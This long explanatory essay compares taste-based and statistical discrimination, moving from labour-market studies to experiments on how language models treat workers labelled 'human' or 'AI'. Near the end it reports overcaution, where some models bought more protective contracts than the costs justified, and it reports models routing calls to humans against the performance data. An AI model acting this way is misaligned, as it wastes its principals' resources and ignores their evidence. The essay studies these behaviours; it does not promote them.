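Altonji and Pierret used pay data to test whether employers learn about workers' ability over time. The data came from a long-running survey of young Americans that included each person's score on a military aptitude test, which employers usually could not see. As workers gained experience, their pay came to depend more on the score and less on years of schooling. We would expect this if employers first judge people by their education and then find out how able they are.

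If employers had been using race to predict ability, the racial pay gap should have been largest early in people's careers and then narrowed as employers learned about the workers themselves. Altonji and Pierret found that, after allowing for test scores and schooling, the gap started small and widened. They concluded that there was little evidence of statistical discrimination by race in wages.

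A gap can also widen because firms train or promote one group less, so this pattern doesn't rule out other kinds of discrimination. The test also covers only people with jobs, and their wages would show little evidence of employers rejecting Black applicants because of a low prior.

In an experiment, Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg (2019) used accounts with male or female names to post questions on a large online mathematics forum where users rate each other's posts. Some accounts were new and others had a history of good ratings. Users rated women's questions lower than men's when the accounts were new, but favoured the women when the accounts had a good history.

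The learning models in the previous section allow a gap to shrink to nothing, but they don't explain why it would reverse when records are equal. In the theory behind the experiment, as Onuchic describes it, each evaluator learns from the ratings of earlier evaluators, who may have been biased. A woman with high ratings may then look especially able because she earned them from evaluators who rated women harshly.

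Suppose a user thinks that 50% of men and 40% of women on the forum write good questions. The user also thinks that other people approve 80% of men's good questions and 40% of their poor ones, but only 60% and 20% of women's. One approval then doubles the odds that a man writes good questions and triples the odds for a woman. After one approval, the user thinks the probability is 67% for either. After three, it is 89% for the man and 95% for the woman.

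Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg concluded that biased beliefs caused the reversal, because in their model it can't happen if all evaluators share the same correct beliefs. But this conclusion depends on the model, and users may have had other reasons to favour successful women. Some might have enjoyed rewarding a woman who did well in a field with few women, which would be a taste that appears only once she has a record.

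### Taking information away

Many job applications in the United States once had a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about records at the start of the hiring process, mainly so that people with records can get an interview. Black Americans are more likely to have a record, so many supporters also expected the laws to reduce racial gaps in hiring.

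Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws banned questions about criminal records on job applications. They varied the applicant's race and criminal record at random. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it.

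This could happen even if employers had no taste for discrimination. Suppose an employer values an applicant without a record at 100 and one with a record at 60. With the box in place, it values Black and white applicants without records equally, at 100. If it believes that 40% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have records, removing the box leads it to value every Black applicant at 84 and every white applicant at 96. Black applicants with records gain 24 points, but those without lose 16. White applicants with records gain the most, at 36.

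In this example, the employer's beliefs about records may also be wrong. If only 20% of Black applicants have a record, an employer with accurate beliefs would value them at 92, so two thirds of the 12-point gap comes from the employer overestimating that share. Agan and Starr thought something like this best explained their results, since the increase looked too large for accurate beliefs.

Their experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, and the applicants were fictitious young men applying for low-skilled jobs, so it can't show how the laws affected employment overall. But it isolates the effect of the missing information well, because the companies and the kinds of applicant stayed the same.

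The result matters for masking, where an organisation hides information to prevent discrimination. Ban-the-box laws hide evidence about the individual but leave the group visible, so employers rely more on the group. Many orchestras instead hide the player's sex by holding auditions behind a screen. The jury can still hear the playing, and women seem to advance more often, though some of the estimates are imprecise. The equivalent for AI agents would be to show an orchestrator each worker's pass rate but not its model name.

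Hiding the label may not help the group that loses out. In *Discrimination and Nepotism*, Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2005) ran experiments that included anonymous partners, who had no clear group. In Belgium, Flemish people and Walloons treated their own group like anonymous partners and the other group worse. If everyone were anonymous, the disfavoured partners would gain and nobody else would lose. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox participants treated secular people like anonymous partners and favoured their own group. There, anonymity would remove the favour without improving anyone's treatment. A researcher can't distinguish these cases by comparing two labels, and so also needs a counterpart with no label.

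### When equal résumés are not enough

Many of these studies compare two counterparts who are identical apart from their group. In a paired audit, researchers send two matched testers to the same employer or seller. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman ran more than 300 paired audits at car dealerships, with testers following the same bargaining script. Dealers quoted lower prices to white men than to Black or female testers. Further evidence suggested that dealers were guessing how much each customer would pay, but Ayres and Siegelman thought the data did not strongly support any single theory.

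James Heckman and Peter Siegelman (1993) pointed out that an unbiased employer can appear to discriminate even when researchers match applicants carefully. This can happen when one group varies more than another in traits that employers care about but researchers don't control, such as motivation, even if both groups have the same average.

Suppose an employer wants a total score of at least 70. The résumé contributes 60 or 80 points, and the uncontrolled traits add or subtract an amount that follows a bell curve. This amount averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 10 points in group A and 20 in group B.

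| Résumé | Group A, callbacks | Group B, callbacks | Group B with a 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 15.9% | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| 80 points | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |

The employer applies the same standard to both groups, a score of 70. An applicant with a weak résumé needs 10 extra points to reach it, and more people in B, the more varied group, have them. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only by losing more than 10 points, and more people in B do that too. Researchers who used only weak résumés would therefore conclude that the employer favours B, and those who used only strong résumés would conclude that it favours A.

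In the last column, the employer actually discriminates, subtracting 5 points from everyone in group B. In a study with weak résumés, B would still get more callbacks than A, so the researcher would get the direction of the discrimination wrong.

The objection also applies to written applications, where the employer never meets the applicants. The percentages can then represent the employer's estimate of how likely an applicant is to be good enough. A test that compared the label "human" with the name of one AI model could have the same problem, because humans vary far more in ability than copies of a single program.

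David Neumark (2012) showed how to correct for this if a study includes both stronger and weaker applicants. His method estimates how much each group varies from how much a better résumé raises its callback rate. In the example, each callback rate corresponds to a number of standard deviations above or below an even chance. Improving the résumé by 20 points moves group A from 1 below to 1 above, a change of 2. It moves the penalised group B from 0.75 below to 0.25 above, a change of 1. The spread in group B must therefore be twice as large as in group A.

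The researcher can then find the résumé score at which each group has an even chance of a callback. It is 70 points for group A and 75 for group B, which recovers the 5-point penalty. The penalty could reflect a taste against group B or a belief that its members are 5 points worse on average. Neumark's correction removes the effect of unequal variation but does not separate these two explanations.

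The method also assumes that a better résumé means the same to employers for either group. If employers pay less attention to one group's credentials, the method will wrongly count this as greater variation. This matters for Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which a better résumé had less effect for Black names. Neumark applied his correction to those data and still found discrimination against Black applicants, but his estimate assumes that employers valued both groups' credentials equally.

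### Two employers with the same applications

Deb and Renou (2021) proposed a test that needs no information about how good the applicants are. It requires at least two decision-makers who see the same evidence. In their example, two employers decide which of three men and three women to interview, and each wants to interview only productive applicants.

| Applicant | Employer 1's decision | Employer 2's decision |
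|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | interview | interview |
| Man 2 | interview | reject |
| Man 3 | reject | reject |
| Woman 1 | reject | reject |
| Woman 2 | reject | interview |
| Woman 3 | interview | interview |

Employers may differ in how confident they need to be before they offer an interview. A lower threshold for Employer 1 would explain why only it invited Man 2. But then it should also have invited Woman 2, whom Employer 2 found good enough. Giving each employer its own threshold therefore cannot explain all six decisions.

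The decisions do fit if each employer can have different thresholds for men and women. Employer 1 is then more lenient than Employer 2 towards men and stricter towards women. Deb and Renou call this suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination. The evidence doesn't show which employer has the taste, since Employer 1 might favour men or Employer 2 might favour women.

The test also assumes that both employers start from the same beliefs. If Employer 1 has a lower opinion of women as a group, it could turn down Woman 2 even if it has no taste for discrimination. This is a serious limitation where false beliefs are likely. Two language models given the same prompt may still have different priors about a label because of their training.

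### Why people object to each kind

All these designs assume that people without a taste for discrimination will act on their beliefs. Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, found that many people refuse to do so. They paid about 3,000 workers to copy lines of characters. In the main experiments, 2,893 UK adults then chose which workers would receive a £2 bonus.

In each decision, participants divided six bonuses between two groups of workers, such as men and women. They could choose how many went to each group or ask for a random draw. They saw how much work each group had completed but knew nothing about individual workers. In some decisions, they also earned more by selecting from one of the groups. Because the researchers set both the groups' output and the participants' earnings, they could study preferences without guessing at the participants' beliefs.

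When the groups had done equal work and paid the participant equally, between 89% and 95% of participants treated them equally, depending on the groups. The most common taste was for non-LGBTQ+ workers, shown by 6.4% of participants, and the least common was for men, shown by 1.7%. Some of these apparent tastes were probably noise, because in a nearly identical second decision, between 10% and 18% of those who had favoured one group switched to favouring the other.

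Participants behaved very differently when one group had done 50% more work on average. When choosing between men and women, 58% favoured the more productive group, compared with 45% for Black and white workers and 39% for LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ workers. They were using group membership to guess who deserved a bonus, which is statistical discrimination, even though they earned nothing extra by it.

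A desire to reward merit seems to lead many people to reject taste-based discrimination but accept statistical discrimination. They seem to think that equal work deserves equal treatment, and that a higher group average justifies giving that group more bonuses, even though some go to people who did less work. On average, 48% of participants discriminated statistically but rejected taste-based discrimination, and 45% rejected both. Gagnon and Nosenzo attribute the rejection of both to a belief that groups should be treated equally even when their averages differ.

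Money changed only some people's choices. When participants could earn more by favouring one of two equally productive groups, 75% refused. When they could earn more by favouring the more productive group, 32% refused. A researcher who measured only the beliefs of that 32% would wrongly expect them to discriminate.

The study may understate some tastes because it defined taste as caring more about one group's welfare. Employers in Becker's model dislike contact with a group, but the participants in this study never met the workers. In a survey of the same people, 22% said they would prefer a workplace with a larger share of women, while only 3.4% favoured women when giving out bonuses.

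People's moral judgments may also depend on how researchers ask about them. Gagnon and Nosenzo cite a 2025 survey by Kuhn and colleagues in which people rated ethnic discrimination about equally unfair whether it was taste-based or statistical. That survey used hypothetical scenarios and described taste as avoiding social contact with a group. When Gagnon and Nosenzo asked about jobs, workers valued a company policy against taste-based discrimination in hiring at 5% of their wage on average, and a policy against statistical discrimination at 3%. One in six valued a policy in favour of statistical discrimination at 2% of their wage or more.

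## Delegation experiments that show the performance of human and AI workers

Some experiments on language models resemble the Airbnb study, in which hosts saw a review of each guest. Researchers show a model how well a human and an AI system perform, then have it choose between them or combine their answers. If the model uses the labels "human" and "AI" only to estimate performance, the labels should have little influence once it has the performance figures.

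### Call-centre work with and without labels

Bashardoust and colleagues (2026) used 480 call-centre scenarios. In each one, a language model read a table of the speed and accuracy of two workers, one human and one AI, and decided which should take the call. Five models made 36,000 decisions across three labelling conditions, one of which left the labels out. This was an average of five decisions for each combination of model, scenario and condition.

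Without labels, every model picked the better worker at least 99.88% of the time. With labels, the models often gave the human a call that the AI would have handled better, according to the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did this in 3.5% of such cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did it in 69.7%. No model made the reverse error in more than 0.58% of cases.

The unlabelled condition rules out the possibility that the models misread the table or could not weigh speed against accuracy. Adding the labels changed their decisions, almost always in the human's favour. Distraction does not explain this pattern, since a distracted model would make mistakes in both directions.

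Haiku was given performance figures for both workers. It followed them almost perfectly when the workers had no labels, but went against them more than two times in three when the workers were labelled. This would show a taste for humans only if the labels left Haiku's expected payoffs unchanged. They may not have, because the figures in the table determine only part of the payoff.

The mistakes were concentrated in emotional calls. A caller whose husband has just died may need patience and sympathy, which a table of speed and accuracy doesn't measure. A model that predicts humans will be more sympathetic would send such calls to the human, which is statistical discrimination based on a quality the table leaves out.

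This pattern is also evidence against a uniform taste for human workers. An agent that valued the label "human" equally on every call would choose the human over a slightly better AI whether the caller was grieving or asking about a delivery date. Its mistakes would cluster in emotional calls only if the AI's advantage happened to be smaller there.

A model could still have a taste that applies only to emotional calls, or it could have learned a rule in training that people in distress should talk to other people. Mistakes on routine calls are therefore a better test for a general taste, because sympathy matters less in those calls and there is less left for the label to predict.

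### The missing column

A researcher could test the statistical explanation by adding a column for how well each worker deals with callers' feelings. The best measure is probably the satisfaction of earlier callers who knew whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Scores from callers who did not know would leave out any dislike of talking to a machine. A model might reasonably take that dislike into account, as the restaurant owner in the earlier example did with his customers' racism.

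Suppose the AI handles 90% of calls accurately and the human 85%, and the agent counts each point of caller satisfaction as half a point of accuracy. Without a satisfaction column, the agent guesses that 80% of callers would be satisfied with the human and 60% with the AI. The human scores 85 + 40 = 125 and the AI 90 + 30 = 120, so the agent picks the human.

The researcher then adds the column, which shows 80% for both workers. This raises the AI's score to 130 and leaves the human's at 125. An agent with no taste for either label switches to the AI, but one that values the label "human" at more than five points stays with the human.

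The researcher would also have to show the new column without labels, to measure how much accuracy the model gives up for satisfied callers. Varying the AI's lead would also help, since this example would miss a taste worth three points. If a model still chose the human when the AI was ahead in every column, it might have a taste for human workers, be neglecting the new evidence, or be following a rule about who should take such calls. Stating in the prompt that the company has no such rule would make the last explanation less likely.

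Language models respond to information other than performance when they delegate. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, had 21 language models and 800 people play a manager who assigns special projects to a human or an AI system. The manager saw the difference in the two workers' expected accuracy and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers told the models that both workers would take the same time and that the accuracy figures already accounted for any effect of enjoyment on effort, so the models had no reason to treat enjoyment as a sign of faster or better work.

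People needed about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy. They would typically give the human a project that the AI did 10 points more accurately if the human enjoyed it 35 points more than their usual work. Most models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but 13 of the 21 differed significantly from people in how much they gave up. Eight of those 13 needed more enjoyment than people did, from about 4 to 25 points for each point of accuracy.

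The weight that models gave to enjoyment depended heavily on the stakes. Seventeen of the models gave it more weight than people did when the prompt described a project as low-stakes, but 19 gave it less weight than people did when the project was high-stakes. In the high-stakes case, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy for five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A model may favour a worker labelled "human" partly because a human can enjoy or hate the work. This preference is a taste only if the company's goals leave out its staff's enjoyment. In the call centre, though, concern for the caller is a more natural explanation than concern for the worker, since few workers would ask for upset callers.

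Collins and colleagues did not design their experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. Every project had one human and one AI candidate, and only the human had an enjoyment score. We would need an unlabelled version, like the one in the call-centre study, to know what the same models would do with the accuracy figures alone.

### Bets on a weaker algorithm

An earlier set of experiments found the opposite preference. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted two studies of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. In the better-known study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The 2026 paper came out in July, but its main experiments date from mid-2024 and used eight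 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Claude 3, so the results are best read as a record of how models behaved then.

In the first experiment, each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The prompt included no performance record for either. All eight models gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. Five rated the human higher on every task, whereas people in the original study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) trusted humans more on 77% of tasks.

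In the second experiment, each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes. It then had to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was the more accurate source in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the source with the better record would have chosen the algorithm in half of them.

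The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether an offender would reoffend. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of prompts, chose the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. GPT-4 Turbo mostly bet on whichever source was better, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model bet roughly at random.

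Bo and colleagues also ran two of the tasks with two algorithms, under names such as "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B". Overall, the models showed no consistent preference for either one, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference in the main experiment, rather than some quirk of the prompt.

We can convert their regression coefficients into the probability that a model bets on the better source in a typical task. The last two rows come from a January 2026 rerun with newer models.

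| Models | Human has the better record | Algorithm has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| Mid-2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| January 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| January 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 bet on the algorithm 78% of the time when it had the better record and 69% of the time when it had the worse one. The difference was only nine points, so they nearly ignored the record. The larger models of the same period clearly used it, with a difference of 64 points, but they still bet on the algorithm about a third of the time when it had the worse record.

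### How strong a prior would justify the bet

An agent with no taste-based preference could still have a reason to back the weaker algorithm if it had initially expected algorithms to be much better. The Beta-prior model shows how strong that expectation has to be.

Suppose the agent's priors for the two sources each carry as much weight as *n* observed predictions, with a mean of *a* for the algorithm and *h* for the human. It then sees the algorithm get 5 of 10 right and the human 9 of 10. Its estimates become:

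algorithm: (*na* + 5)/(*n* + 10)

human: (*nh* + 9)/(*n* + 10)

The denominators are the same, so the algorithm ranks higher only if *n*(*a* − *h*) is greater than 4. The algorithm made four fewer correct predictions in the record, so the agent's prior must favour it by the equivalent of more than four correct predictions.

If the agent initially expects 80% accuracy from the algorithm and 60% from the human, its priors have to be worth more than 20 predictions each, twice the length of the record. If it expects 75% and 65%, they have to be worth more than 40. An agent whose priors are worth only ten predictions has to start with expected accuracies more than 40 percentage points apart.

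An agent has some reason to expect algorithms to do better than human experts. Researchers have compared experts with statistical formulas for decades, the formulas have often done better, and the models have probably learned from much of that work. But the prior is about a single algorithm, and algorithms vary widely in quality. A prior with the weight of 40 predictions would be hard to defend for an algorithm that the agent knows nothing about.

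The trust ratings make a strong prior even less plausible, because the same models had rated human experts above algorithms. If those ratings reflected expected accuracy, *a* − *h* was negative, and no value of *n* could justify betting on the weaker algorithm.

However, the trust ratings may have reflected whether there was someone to hold responsible if things went wrong, which is irrelevant to a bet. The two prompts were also worded differently. The betting prompt began "We've built an algorithm", which suggests an algorithm made for the task, while the rating prompt referred only to "an algorithm".

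Taste would also have to be strong to explain the bets. If the two priors have the same mean, the human's expected lead after ten predictions is 4/(*n* + 10), and taste would have to exceed this lead to reverse the bet. The lead is 20 percentage points with priors worth ten predictions and 10 points with priors worth 30.

If an agent has both priors and a taste that favour the algorithm, each can be weaker and the agent will still bet on the algorithm. Suppose the priors carry as much weight as ten predictions and favour the algorithm by 20 points. They halve the human's lead to 10 points, so a taste of just over 10 points is enough to outweigh the rest. We can't tell from the bets whether an agent has such priors, such a taste, or both.

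The actual records did not always match the nominal rates. In the example prompt that Bo and colleagues print, the weaker source is right six times out of ten, so a prior equivalent to just over three extra predictions would be enough. If chance determined whether each prediction was right, the weaker source would have matched or beaten the stronger one in only about 3% of prompts, far too few to explain the results.

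For the smaller models, evidence neglect is a simpler explanation than a very strong prior or taste. If a model makes little use of the twenty predictions, even a slight bias towards algorithms, which could be a prior or a taste, is enough for it to bet on algorithms most of the time.

### The same bets in January 2026

The six newer models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. They were much better at backing the stronger source, as the table shows. They still backed the stronger source slightly more often when it was the algorithm, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

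The trust ratings changed direction. Averaged over all tasks, five of the six models showed no significant difference in trust between humans and algorithms, and GPT-5 trusted algorithms slightly more. When Bo and colleagues counted only which received the higher rating, all six models favoured the algorithm more often than chance.

This also reversed the gap between the models' stated preferences (their ratings) and revealed preferences (their bets). In 2024, every model favoured the human more often in its ratings than in its bets, and the median model did so 2.6 times as often. In 2026, all six models showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was not clear for two of them.

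Neither result shows that the models claim one preference and act on another, because they saw a track record only when they bet. A person can trust doctors in general and still consistently bet against a doctor who has been wrong five times out of ten. A fairer comparison would show the model the same ten predictions both when it states its preference and when it bets.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the models had become better at reasoning, and that their training data included more favourable views of AI than before. Better reasoning could explain the bets even if the models' attitudes to humans and algorithms had not changed. The models would have counted each source's successes more accurately, and nine successes against five is enough to overcome most priors.

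For the same reason, the rerun doesn't show that the newer models have no taste for algorithms. If an agent's priors for the human and the algorithm had the same mean and were each worth ten predictions, a taste worth 15 points would not have changed any of its bets. A test with longer and closer records could detect a smaller taste. If the human had 160 of 200 predictions right and the algorithm 150, the same agent would need a taste of only about five points to back the algorithm.

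### Combining two forecasts

In each round of a task in *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4 received two numerical predictions and combined them into its own, so it did not have to choose one source. It also saw the previous round's true value and each source's error. In some conditions one source was a human and the other a machine-learning model. In others, both had the same label or neither had one.

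The researchers measured how much weight GPT-4 gave each source by how close its answer came to that source's prediction. If the human predicts 40 and the algorithm predicts 60, an answer of 52 gives the human a weight of 40% and the algorithm 60%.

When the two sources had errors of similar size, a source labelled as human received about 1.5 percentage points less weight than an unlabelled one. A source labelled as machine learning received 0.2 points less, which could easily be chance. These effects are small; in the example above, losing 1.5 points of weight would move GPT-4's answer from 52 to 52.3. The penalty for the human label grew to 2.5 points when the human source had the larger errors and came second in the prompt.

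The true preference may be somewhat larger than these estimates. The two weights in a round always add up to 100%, so when both sources have the same label, their weights average 50% whatever the label is. Only mixed pairs can show a preference for one label over the other, but the estimates pool them with same-label pairs.

Feng and colleagues' estimates show that GPT-4 penalised human and algorithmic errors about equally, although they conclude that it penalised human errors more severely. For each additional unit of error in the previous round, a source lost 0.289 points of weight if it was labelled human and 0.301 points if it was labelled machine learning. The algorithm received more weight because it started with a lead of about 1.8 points when neither source had made an error, and it kept nearly all of that lead as errors grew.

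GPT-4 penalised mistakes more heavily when the labels were disclosed. An unlabelled source lost only 0.226 points for each unit of error, and disclosing the labels increased that loss by about the same amount for both kinds of source.

GPT-4 consistently favoured algorithms, almost regardless of recent errors. This could reflect taste or a prior belief that algorithms are slightly more accurate. GPT-4 had only the previous round to go on, and one result should not move a prior very far, so an agent with that belief would have behaved in much the same way. The belief would have been wrong in two of the three experiments, where the researchers had chosen human and algorithmic predictions with similar errors. Acting on it there would be inaccurate statistical discrimination.

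GPT-4's stated trust in each source was a poor guide to its behaviour. When the researchers asked it to score that trust in the first experiment, the scores did not differ significantly by label, although the weights did.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | Evidence about the workers | Models | Which label the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashardoust and colleagues | Table of speed and accuracy | Five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human, mainly in emotional calls |
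| Bo and colleagues, ratings | None | Eight from 2024 | Human |
| Bo and colleagues, bets | Ten predictions each | Eight from 2024 | Algorithm |
| Bo and colleagues, repeated ratings | None | Six, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Algorithm, slightly |
| Bo and colleagues, repeated bets | Ten predictions each | Six, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Possibly algorithm, slightly |
| Feng and colleagues | Error in the previous round | GPT-4 | Algorithm, slightly |

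Newer models clearly behave differently from those of 2024, but this can't explain all the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave humans more than two thirds of the calls that the AI would have handled better, yet it scored algorithms above human experts more often than below them in the repeated ratings.

The type of task probably matters more. In the repeated ratings, the newer models still tended to prefer human experts for subjective and interpretive tasks, although their ratings averaged close to neutral across all tasks. Comforting an upset caller resembles those subjective tasks, whereas algorithms have a good reputation for forecasting numbers and predicting heart disease from patient data.

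These models preferred one kind of worker for consolation and the other for forecasting. Beliefs about who is good at each task would produce this pattern, whereas a single taste for humans would make an agent prefer them in every task. The result favours the statistical explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model could also have learned a different taste for each kind of task.

The wording of the label also matters. In the 2024 ratings, Bo and colleagues found that the models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" less. The call-centre study described an AI worker, while the bets described a purpose-built algorithm. These descriptions could easily lead a model to expect different levels of ability.

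The word "human" covers just as wide a range. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that several friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was wrong about half the time, and the prompts included no track records. When told that nine experts had given the wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models repeated it 37% of the time, compared with 16% when the nine were other language models. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

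Bajaj and Tiganj also had one human and one language model disagree. The models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the question set, but with a friend in only 28% to 40%. A taste for humans would presumably extend to friends, so the difference looks more like a guess about who is likely to know the answer. The word "expert" may also prompt a model to defer without estimating anyone's accuracy.

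The experiments' results may differ partly because the bets involved a specific professional, such as a cardiologist, while GPT-4 combined forecasts from a source described only as human. Feng and colleagues suggest that calling the source a "human expert" would reduce the penalty, but they report no condition that tested this.

The form of the evidence also matters. The call-centre models could read two workers' speed and accuracy from a table, but in the bets, models had to compare twenty predictions with ten outcomes and count the successes. A model that counts badly will rely more on the label, whether because of a prior or a taste, so the same model could show a larger label gap when given raw predictions than when given a summary of them.

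Current models still vary in how well they act on evidence about a partner. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a partner's work might be faulty. The prompts gave all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the best decision about 81% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 99%. Haiku's lower score makes its near-perfect choices in the unlabelled call-centre condition more informative, because they show that it could use that particular table.

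Many mistakes in these scenarios came from too much caution. In one scenario, the model had to choose a contract for a partner. The cheapest policy was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner had succeeded and switch to a performance-based one if it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but in both cases they paid for more than they needed.

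Chu and Huang did not compare human and AI partners, but a model this cautious might treat the human as the safer choice for a sensitive decision, much as Aigner and Cain's risk-averse employers prefer workers whose ability is easier to judge. It would then reject an AI worker with better performance figures without having a taste-based preference for humans. If the prompt gave it reason to think the AI was safer, the same caution would lead it to choose the AI.

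## Games and allocation tasks with labelled counterparts

Delegation experiments test what a model expects of a counterpart's work. Games can test other expectations, such as how well a counterpart reasons or whether it will cooperate. Researchers can also vary how much those expectations matter by choosing different tasks. In a guessing game, an agent's best choice depends entirely on what its opponents do. In public goods and trust games, the counterpart's choices determine only part of the agent's payoff. When an agent divides points between other people or agents, the recipients do nothing, so a label gap must come from something other than expectations about their behavior.

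### Guessing what the others will guess

In "guess two-thirds of the average", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out guesses 22, and one who expects them to guess 22 guesses 15. Economists call these levels 1, 2 and 3 of reasoning. Repeating the steps forever leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own guess.

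In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this game. Each model played 50 times in each of three conditions, in which it was told that its opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", for a total of 4,200 trials. Kim focuses on 21 models that guessed lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. The median guess among these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

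In a large group, a player who guesses 20 expects the others to average about 30, while one who guesses 0 expects about 0. The label therefore seems to have changed the models' predictions of their opponents' guesses. A taste for or against humans would not easily produce this result, because a guess gives nothing to the other players. A model that favoured humans could lose deliberately by guessing 100, but 20 is a good guess for beating typical human players.

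Alternatively, the words "AI models" may have prompted some models to give the textbook answer of 0 without any expectation about their opponents. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the seven models outside Kim's main group, had a median guess of 0 against all opponents, including humans. A researcher could test this explanation by telling a model that its AI opponents averaged 40 in earlier games. A model acting on a belief about its opponents should then guess about 27, while one giving the textbook answer would still guess 0.

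Kim describes the prompts' wording inconsistently. The prompts printed in the methods section refer to "other AI models", but the results section uses the phrase "advanced AI models". If the prompts did include the word "advanced", it could account for part of the drop to 0. Kim has released the code and raw data, so other researchers can check which wording the models received.

### Whether the models were right about their opponents

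The guess of 20 against humans looks accurate. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students guessed 29 on average when they played each other, and two-thirds of that is about 19.

Other evidence is less favourable to the models. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of game, and HSE University reports that it tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The headline of a summary from SUFE, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study*, suggests that these models expected people to reason further than they do and so guessed too low. The best guess also depends on who is playing, since game theory experts guess much closer to 0 than students do.

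Whether 0 is a good guess against AIs depends even more on the opponents. If all 28 of Kim's models played one another, each choosing its average guess against "other AI models", the overall average would be 8.6 and the target about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose average guess was about 5.3, would come closest. A guess of 0 would miss the target by 5.8, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average guess of 7.4, would miss by 1.6.

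Twelve of the 21 models in Kim's main group had a median guess of 0 against other AIs. If only those twelve played, the average would be about 1.6 and the target about 1, so a guess of 0 would be very close. Their belief that AIs play 0 would be true largely because they all held it, much like the firms' beliefs in Coate and Loury's model.

Older models reasoned at lower levels. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, language-model agents playing one another reasoned only at levels 0 to 1, below the levels usually found in people. Those levels correspond to guesses between about 33 and 50. The label "AI models" does not distinguish opponents like these from the twelve models that mostly play 0. Guessing 0 is therefore accurate statistical discrimination if the opponents are among the twelve, but inaccurate if they are like the older models.

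### People playing against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes also had their students play against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, which they described as "advanced". The students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. Their average guess fell from 29 against other students to 23 against the chatbots, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

Practice may explain part of this fall, because the students always played each other first. In three of the four sessions, they had already tried several versions of the game before playing the relevant version against people. In those sessions, the difference was only 4.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

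Eleven students guessed 0 against the chatbots. Six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. A researcher who saw only the guesses could not have distinguished these two beliefs.

Both beliefs were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, the versions used, had each picked 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, though, since any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. Even a guess of 0 wins, because the target is then 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. False beliefs like these could persist over many rounds if players learned only whether they had won.

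### Why a lower guess is weak evidence of self-awareness

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, which the paper defines as the ability to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent. By this definition, 21 of the 28 models are self-aware.

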